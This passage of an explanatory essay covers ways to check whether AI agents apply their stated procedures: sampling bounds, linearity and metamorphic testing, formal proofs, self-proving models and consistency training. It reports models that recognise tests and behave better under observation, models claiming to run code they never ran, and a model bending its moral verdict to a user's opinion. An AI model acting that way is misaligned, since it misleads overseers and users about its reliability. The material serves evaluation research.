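The bounds above apply only to questions drawn at random from the scope, because the examiner needs a random sample to estimate how often the agent fails across the whole scope. But random draws seldom include rare cases. A kind of question with a frequency of 0.002% has only about an 11% chance of appearing in 5,760 draws. The full carry cascade in five-digit addition, with a frequency of 0.0045%, has a 23% chance, and the examiner would need about 67,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing one.

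These cases are too rare to change the verdict on their own, but they matter if the agent's later work differs from the scope. For example, two whole amounts that add up to exactly 100,000 nearly always produce a long cascade, so an agent that checks how people have divided a budget of that size may see almost nothing but long cascades.

If a program does the comparing, the number of random draws can be much larger. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3.7 per million for small adding models that got a million questions right, using an interval slightly more cautious than the formula used here. But a million random five-digit sums would contain only about 45 full cascades, and a model that got all 45 right could still fail on up to 6% of cascades.

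### Questions chosen for their structure

An examiner who knows which cases are difficult can ask about them directly. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) predicted from the internals of a one-layer model that it would have trouble with long carries, and experiments confirmed this. For some of their tests, they wrote more than 100 questions by hand, covering every type of carry in every position where it can occur. Thousands of random questions could easily have missed some of these combinations.

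Some difficult cases only become obvious after a failure. When Quirke, Neo and Barez trained models to subtract, an early version answered −000000 instead of +000000 when both numbers were the same. In random six-digit questions, the two numbers match once in a million. An examiner thinking only about borrowing would probably not have included such a question.

Published errors can also help in choosing which questions to check. Bie and colleagues found that most of the models' addition mistakes were of two types. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few digits. In a close carry error, it carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10. Together, these accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These models are no longer the newest, and the prompt asked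 for just the answer, but questions that invite these mistakes are a sensible place to start with any model.

The close carry errors looked largely independent, with each close carry about equally likely to go wrong. In a random 20-digit sum, about four columns total 9 or 10. If each goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the model fails on about 0.4% of such sums. If every column totals 9, as in a 20-digit version of 12,345 + 87,654, the model fails on about 2%. One such question is therefore as likely to expose a close carry error as five random ones.

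Misalignment errors follow a less intuitive pattern. GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three, and Bie and colleagues found that its accuracy on long numbers was higher when their length was a multiple of three. An examiner who tested only 30, 60 and 90 digits would overestimate its accuracy. A model may also add 29-digit numbers less accurately than 30-digit numbers, which would be surprising in a pupil.

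The failure rate on chosen questions can differ from the rate over the whole scope, so the examiner multiplies the failure rate for each kind of question by that kind's share of the scope and adds the results. Full cascades, for example, are so rare that failing on half of them adds only 0.00002 to an agent's overall failure rate. If the examiner doesn't know the share, they can still use a failure on a chosen question to refute the claim that the agent always applies its procedure, but they can't tell how much the failure matters.

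### Searching for failures

A third approach is to use the agent itself to find where it fails. This is particularly useful for language models, which may answer the same question correctly thousands of times and then get it wrong. *Importance sampling* deliberately makes such a failure more common, then corrects the estimate by giving each failure less weight. Suppose a model gives a certain bad answer with probability 0.0001, and an altered version gives it with probability 0.2. In 500 attempts, the altered version gives it about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as only 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability. Five hundred attempts with the original model would have only about a 5% chance of producing the bad answer even once.

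*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a given request. Its altered versions are deliberately unsafe copies of the model, and 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. An examiner using this method would need to alter the model and see the probability each version assigns to an answer, which usually requires the developer's help.

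*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, not from an altered copy. At intervals, the method shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. It picks these answers using signals from inside the model, so it also needs more access than an ordinary user has.

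A search for failures that finds none is weak evidence that they are rare, because it may have missed the questions where they occur. Unlike a random sample of questions with no failures, it puts no reliable limit on the failure rate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that methods for estimating very small probabilities can be biased or collapse to an estimate of zero. The examiner can reasonably use a search to discover new kinds of failure, but should rely on random draws for the verdict.

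### Checks that need no answer key

Sometimes the examiner has no program to compare with, or wants to avoid trusting one. In a 1993 paper, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to test certain procedures using only the agent's own answers. Suppose an agent says that it multiplies any number by 47, and let *f*(*x*) be its answer for *x*. If it is always right, then for all *x* and *y*

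f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

The agent might answer 1,081 for 23, 1,692 for 36 and 2,773 for 59. Since 23 + 36 = 59, the first two answers should add up to the last, and the examiner can confirm that they do using only addition.

*Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) gives the theorem behind the test. It applies to groups, which are roughly sets whose elements one can add and subtract without leaving the set, like the hours on a clock. The examiner draws *x* and *y* at random, with every value equally likely, asks the agent for *f*(*x*), *f*(*y*) and *f*(*x* + *y*), and checks whether *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*). Let ε be the smallest share of the agent's answers that would have to change for this equation to hold for every pair. If ε is 0, the equation always holds. Otherwise it fails with a probability of at least ε/2 or 1/6, whichever is smaller.

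The theorem is not obvious, because an agent's wrong answers might happen to be consistent with each other. The proof rules this out by comparing many estimates of each answer. For a given *x*, each *y* gives *f*(*x* + *y*) − *f*(*y*) as an estimate of the right value of *f*(*x*). If the equation fails for less than a sixth of all pairs, more than two thirds of the estimates for any *x* agree. These majority values satisfy the equation everywhere, and the share of the agent's own answers that differ from them is at most twice the failure rate.

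When errors are rare, a simpler argument gives a stronger guarantee. The equation always fails if exactly one of the three answers is wrong. The probability that only *f*(*x*) is wrong is at least ε − 2ε², and the same is true for each of the other two answers, so the equation fails with a probability of at least 3ε − 6ε². According to Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld had shown a failure probability of at least 2ε/9, and later work raised this to 3ε − 6ε² for small ε and to 2/9 once ε reaches a quarter. For functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit, Bellare and colleagues proved that the equation fails with a probability of at least ε.

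If ε equals the cap of 0.00052, the better figure gives a failure probability of about 0.00156 per test, so about 1,920 tests without a failure are enough for 95% confidence. Each test uses three questions, for a total of 5,760. This is the same number as with marked answers, but nobody has to mark the answers here. With the weaker guarantee of ε/2, the examiner would need about 34,600 questions.

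The test doesn't show which function the agent computes, so an agent that multiplies everything by 46 passes every time. To test for a specific function, the examiner also needs a value known to be right. Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, obtain one by choosing a power of two, because multiplying by it in binary only requires adding zeros at the end. Whole numbers below a limit do not form a group, since their sum can exceed the limit. To handle this, their test splits a random number into two others and, if their sum is too large, corrects for the known excess.

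The proof is elementary, but it requires far more checks. To have a 75% chance of catching a program that is wrong on an eighth of its inputs, the test runs one kind of check 96 times and another about 709 times. With an answer key, 11 random questions would be enough.

Devadas and Rubinfeld's approach also works for addition, treated as a function of two numbers. The answers to 147 + 255 and 310 + 122 should add up to the answer to 457 + 377. If the agent misses a carry and gives 302 for the first sum, but gets the other two right, the first two answers will add up to 100 less than the third.

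The examiner can also use the voting argument to correct an answer. If an agent is wrong on 0.1% of all numbers, its answer for one particular number may be wrong every time. The examiner can instead choose a random *y*, ask for *f*(*x* + *y*) and *f*(*y*), and subtract. Both questions are random, so the result is right at least 99.8% of the time for any *x*.

All this assumes that the agent's answer to one question does not depend on the others. A language model that sees all three in one conversation might adjust its last answer to fit the first two, so the examiner should ask them in separate conversations. The guarantee also treats all numbers as equally likely. If people mostly ask the agent about small numbers, a low error rate over all numbers is weak evidence that it answers those correctly.

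### Consistency in language

Software testers use the same idea, called *metamorphic testing*, for programs whose correct output is unknown or impractical to determine. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that classifies text as positive or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that carries the same feeling should not change the classification. If it does, at least one of the two classifications is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

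In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such relations from earlier research. They used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models. Having a person judge each test at $10 would have cost $5.6 million.

No theorem supports these relations. A model that calls every text positive satisfies the synonym rule, so passing such tests is no substitute for marked answers. But a failure can be very informative, particularly if the relation follows from the agent's own explanation. If an agent says that it compares weights, and answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and a pea is heavier than a feather, it should also answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a feather. The examiner can check this without knowing any of the weights. Similarly, GPT-5.2's stated reasons in the car dilemmas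 did not depend on anyone's sex, so swapping the men and the women should not have changed its choice, but it did.

Such a check works only if the relation follows from the explanation. A synonym may change the tone of a sentence, and "heavier on average" doesn't mean "heavier". At a cap of 0.00052, even a few badly chosen pairs would make a good agent look inconsistent, so a person should read the failures before drawing a conclusion.

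### Agents that recognise a test

Every calculation so far depends on the agent answering test questions as it would answer the same questions in ordinary use. If it can tell a test from ordinary use, it may follow its procedure carefully during the test and take shortcuts afterwards. Suppose it recognises 80% of the covered checks and behaves well on those. Only the other 20% are informative, so the examiner needs 14,400 covered checks instead of 2,880, and no number would be enough if the agent recognised all of them.

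*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models using 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. The models rated a random test record as more likely to be a test than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

*EvalDetectBench* measures only whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it acts on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that the two can differ substantially. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1% between when they seemed to be observed and when they did not. This is reassuring about large changes in behaviour, but a 1% difference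 in the rate of ridiculous answers would still be about 19 times the cap.

The best precaution is to use real users' questions when checking the questions the explanation covers. A program can compare the agent's answers with the stated procedure after the agent has given them, so there is no separate test for the agent to recognise. Questions the explanation doesn't cover are harder to check this way, because a person has to mark the answers and may need the users' permission to read them.

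## Can running, proving or training replace trust?

An examiner can test whether an agent keeps to its explanation by asking it questions the explanation covers. A developer can also reduce how much the examiner must take on trust. A computer can run the stated procedure, someone can supply proofs, or the developer can train the agent until its explanations and answers agree.

### Running the explanation

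If the explanation is a program and a computer runs it to get the answer, then the explanation produced the answer by construction.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking models to use *chain of code*, a method that Chengshu Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, but where a line calls for judgement, such as deciding whether a remark is sarcastic, the model supplies the result itself. That same year, Qing Lyu and colleagues proposed *faithful chain of thought*, in which the model translates the question into a formal language and a separate solver computes the answer from the translation. Chatbots and coding agents now routinely write and run programs.

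The guarantee covers only the lines that the interpreter ran, so the examiner still has to trust the model about the sarcastic remark. The examiner also needs the interpreter's record, because models have reported running code that they never ran. The record should include the output, since a model can miscopy 1,440 as 1,404.

Reliable application is harder to secure. Suppose a school is taking 147 pupils and 11 teachers to a museum, and each coach seats 52 people and costs £360. What will the coaches cost? The right program computes

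⌈people / seats⌉ × price,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 158 people, this gives four coaches and a cost of £1,440. But the model has to turn the story into numbers, choose the program and decide to call it, and it can go wrong each time:

| What the model does | What the computer runs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistake | ⌈158 / 52⌉ × 360 | £1,440 |
| Leaves out the teachers | ⌈147 / 52⌉ × 360 | £1,080 |
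| Chooses a program that rounds to the nearest whole number | 3 × 360 | £1,080 |
| Chooses a program that doesn't round | 158 / 52 × 360 | £1,093.85 |
| Estimates the cost without calling a program | Nothing | About £1,100 |

The wrong program may still give the right answer on a single run. If only 147 people had been travelling, rounding to the nearest whole number would have given the correct answer of three coaches. The last mistake is hard to predict from the explanation, because a model that calls the program only when a sum looks difficult will skip it for some of the questions the explanation covers.

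Running the program makes some mistakes easier to see. Anyone who reads "people = 147" beside a question that mentions teachers can spot the error without doing the division, but somebody has to read it. If the explanation covers half the scope, the cap on ridiculous answers allows about one bad answer in 960 covered questions. A model that mistranslates one question in a hundred will exceed that limit, however well the program works.

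The developer can avoid this for questions in a fixed format. If a question arrives as "36 × 58", a simple parser can send it straight to the multiplication program, so the model has nothing to translate or decide. Both assumptions then hold for these questions, and the examiner can concentrate on the word problems. However, the verdict applies to the whole system, not to the model without its parser.

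### Proving the procedure correct

A computer that faithfully runs a faulty program will produce faulty answers. A formal proof can rule out such faults. Its logical steps are so explicit that a computer can check each one, and it can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot.

A proof that a procedure is correct shows that it gives good answers to every question it covers, but not that the agent used it or will apply it reliably. A pupil can recite long multiplication, which is provably correct, and then guess the answer. The proof becomes useful to an examiner when a computer runs the procedure, because then only the steps outside the program remain in doubt.

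Until recently, proofs about real software took too much work for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of the seL4 operating system kernel, whose verification took 20 person-years. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, have since used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made software that other programs use. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, which is far more than anyone would read.

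Nobody has to read the proofs, because a separate program called Rocq checked them. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had predicted such a change ten months earlier in *Prediction* (2025). He argued that writing proofs suits language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

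Around then, models still often failed at this kind of work. *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, a forum post from late 2025, describes a test in which models had to write programs that provably met a given specification. They succeeded in 27% of cases in the language Lean, 44% in Verus/Rust and 82% in Dafny. These failures waste time, but they are much less dangerous than wrong answers to ordinary questions because the checker catches them.

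Proofs can also find bugs that random tests miss, as happened with these libraries. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report on the project, Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Ordinary tests had missed such bugs for years, much as random sums rarely include a carry through every column. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

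A proof is only as useful as its specification. If an image decoder returned a black rectangle for every photograph, Claude could still prove that it never crashes, but anyone scoring the pictures would give it zero. To use a proof in place of a score, an examiner needs a specification of a good answer. Such a specification is easy to write for multiplication, but nobody knows how to write one for most questions about literature. The guarantees in this project also apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V chips, in a simplified model of Linux.

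### A proof with every answer

An agent can also prove each answer separately. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call such a model *self-proving*. Their example is computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both exactly.

Suppose the model answers 53 for 212 and 159. As proof, it supplies the numbers 1 and −1. A short program, the *verifier*, then checks two things:

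- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.
- 53 divides both 212 and 159.

The first check shows that no common divisor is larger than 53, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53. The second shows that 53 is a common divisor. If the model had answered 51, no pair of numbers would have passed. The verifier needs only two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, and doesn't have to find the divisor itself.

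Other problems may require the verifier to question the model over several rounds. A verifier must have two properties. *Completeness* means that some honest prover can always convince it of a correct answer. *Soundness* means that, for every question and every wrong answer, no prover can convince it with a probability above a small limit *s*. For common divisors, *s* is 0. If the verifier accepts a model's proofs for a share β of random questions, then at least a share β − *s* of the model's answers are correct.

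Soundness holds for each question separately, so the examiner no longer needs to know which questions an explanation covers. It also doesn't matter whether the model used the explanation to reach its answer, since the proof is just as good if the model guessed 53. The verifier checks the next answer too, so the examiner doesn't need to assume that the model will apply the explanation reliably.

Amit and colleagues trained small models on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

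| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Suppose every wrong divisor counts as a ridiculous answer and "I don't know" earns a little credit. The model that learned only answers is wrong 0.2% of the time, nearly four times the cap, so it fails the test. The model in the last row is wrong more often, 1.4% of the time, but it can pass by saying "I don't know" whenever the verifier rejects its proof. It then answers about 96% of the questions, all correctly. The examiner still needs a sample to estimate the 96%, but not to establish that the accepted answers are right.

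The intermediate steps in the last row came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding common divisors. The models proved more answers than they could have if they had only carried out as many steps as their training examples contained. They had evidently learned something more, and an examiner can accept their proofs without knowing what it was.

The method works only where someone can write a verifier. In theory, that includes every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but the model may take impractically long to find the proof. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer half the time, requiring the answer to pass 11 independent runs reduces that chance to one in 2,048, just below the cap. In the experiments, each model learned only one task.

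Translation is a problem here too. Someone might ask for the largest square tile that exactly covers a floor of 212 by 159 cm. If the model misreads the length as 221 cm, it can answer 1 cm and give a proof that is correct only for a floor of 221 by 159 cm.

The later *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier too, instead of using a handwritten one. This could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody knows how to write a verifier. But the guarantee then depends on how well that training has worked, and the examiner has to test the verifier.

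Many developers use verifiers only to train a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that machine learning has mainly used games between a prover and a verifier for training, whereas a verifier checks every answer a self-proving model gives. Rewarding models for verifiably correct answers is now widespread, and Amit and colleagues regard it as an application of their own training method. Such rewards can make a model right more often, but a user who receives an answer without a proof still has no guarantee that it is correct.

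### Making explanations and answers agree

Most explanations are neither programs nor accompanied by proofs. A developer can still train a model so that its explanations match its other answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this requires a different kind of training objective. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can miss a contradiction between two answers that each look reasonable. They propose scoring groups of answers together. In one version, training maximises

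L + λ × C,

where L is the usual training score and C is the average consistency, counting 0 for answers that agree and −1 for answers that conflict. The number λ determines how much consistency matters. Without L, a model could achieve perfect consistency by never committing itself to anything. An agent that did so would fail the passing grade in most scopes.

Pres and colleagues distinguish between changing a model's descriptions of itself to fit its behaviour and changing its behaviour to fit the descriptions. Suppose an agent states the loose rule that every fourth year is a leap year but answers correctly for all the years from 1601 to 2400. If training changes the answers to fit the rule, the agent becomes consistent but gets 1700, 2100 and four other years wrong, which is enough to exceed the cap. If training changes the explanation to the exact Gregorian rule, every answer stays right.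 If the agent had instead stated the exact rule but got 2100 wrong, the answer would need to change. The consistency score is the same in all these cases, so the developer can't use it to decide which part to correct.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, trained a model on consistent examples. They built these in two steps:

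1. GPT-4 read a question with its explanation and wrote further questions that the explanation would answer.
2. Claude 2 answered the new questions, with instructions to stay consistent with the original explanation.

They then trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on the results. The danger is that a consistent answer can be false. In their own example, a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, so the consistent answer about penguins is that they can fly too.

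When another language model acted as the observer, training raised the share of related answers that matched the observer's predictions from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. Accuracy on those seven also rose on average, from 66.5% to 68.8%, although it fell on three of them. Training therefore didn't generally make answers more consistent by making them less accurate. About one in five answers on the seven new datasets still contradicted the prediction the observer made from the explanation.

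Training changed both explanations and answers. Asked whether the series *The Flash* would get a fourth season, the model first explained that television shows are typically cancelled after three seasons. None of its related answers fitted this claim, and after training it gave a more precise explanation. In another case, the answers changed instead. Before and after training, the model explained that one superhero film came out after another by giving their release years, 2014 and 2015, but the share of related answers that fitted this explanation rose from 6% to 95%.

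### Rewarding explanations that predict

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, aim mainly to change the explanation. Their training signal comes from the prediction test described earlier:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without it.
2. A second language model reads the first question, chain of thought and answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
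3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to state how the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the second model predicts correctly.
4. Training makes chains that led to correct predictions more likely and misleading ones less likely.

The researchers also included many of the model's existing answers to the questions without cues, to keep those answers from changing during training.

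In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, notes her opinion in its chain of thought and agrees with her, without stating that her opinion affected its answer. After training, it first reasons that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gives the same answer as before. The model still fits its answer to the user's opinion, but an examiner can now see from the explanation that the answer isn't an independent moral judgement.

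On a set of logic problems, the second model detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer before training and 87% after it, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. An observer who saw only the model's answers did about as well as before, so the improvement came from the explanations. Asking for faithful explanations without training worked much less well, even when the prompt described the test.

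Training improved predictions far less on related questions without planted cues. Hase and Potts had a language model write these questions, for instance by asking about a different material or changing "most" to "least", and kept those on which the model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer. On the logic problems, predictions improved by about two percentage points. On two of the four datasets in the main comparison, the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better explanations. Predictions didn't improve on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge.

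This kind of training mainly supports reliable application, because it rewards explanations for predicting other answers. It supports the claim of use less directly. In the doughnut example, the trained model's explanation correctly identifies the user's opinion as the reason its answer changed. That doesn't show that the model first reached the opposite verdict and then switched to the user's, as its chain of thought describes.

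### Beyond the training questions

Some of the gains from such training spread to cases it did not cover. Hase and Potts found large improvements even on cues that training had never used. When they trained a smaller model on one dataset with cues, its explanations also revealed the influence of cues on three other datasets, which included questions about medicine and ethics.

The gains were smaller when the cue was against an option instead of for one, for example when a comment in the question marked an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts measured this with a score that combines the share of influenced answers the observer detects with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. For Qwen3-235B, training raised this score from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Training on cues also did not improve predictions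 for the related questions without cues, and training on those questions did not improve predictions for cues.

Pres and colleagues suggest that training models on many forms of consistency might also make them consistent in ways they weren't trained on, just as training on examples of instructions taught models to follow new kinds of instructions. They report no experiment that tests this. They also cite a study in which consistency training made deliberately altered models more inclined to agree with users. Human judges might not prevent this, because a plausible explanation can persuade them that two answers are consistent when they aren't.

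An examiner should test a trained model on kinds of questions that its developer did not use, because a model that has learned to report when a professor's recommendation changed its answer may still not report when a warning did.
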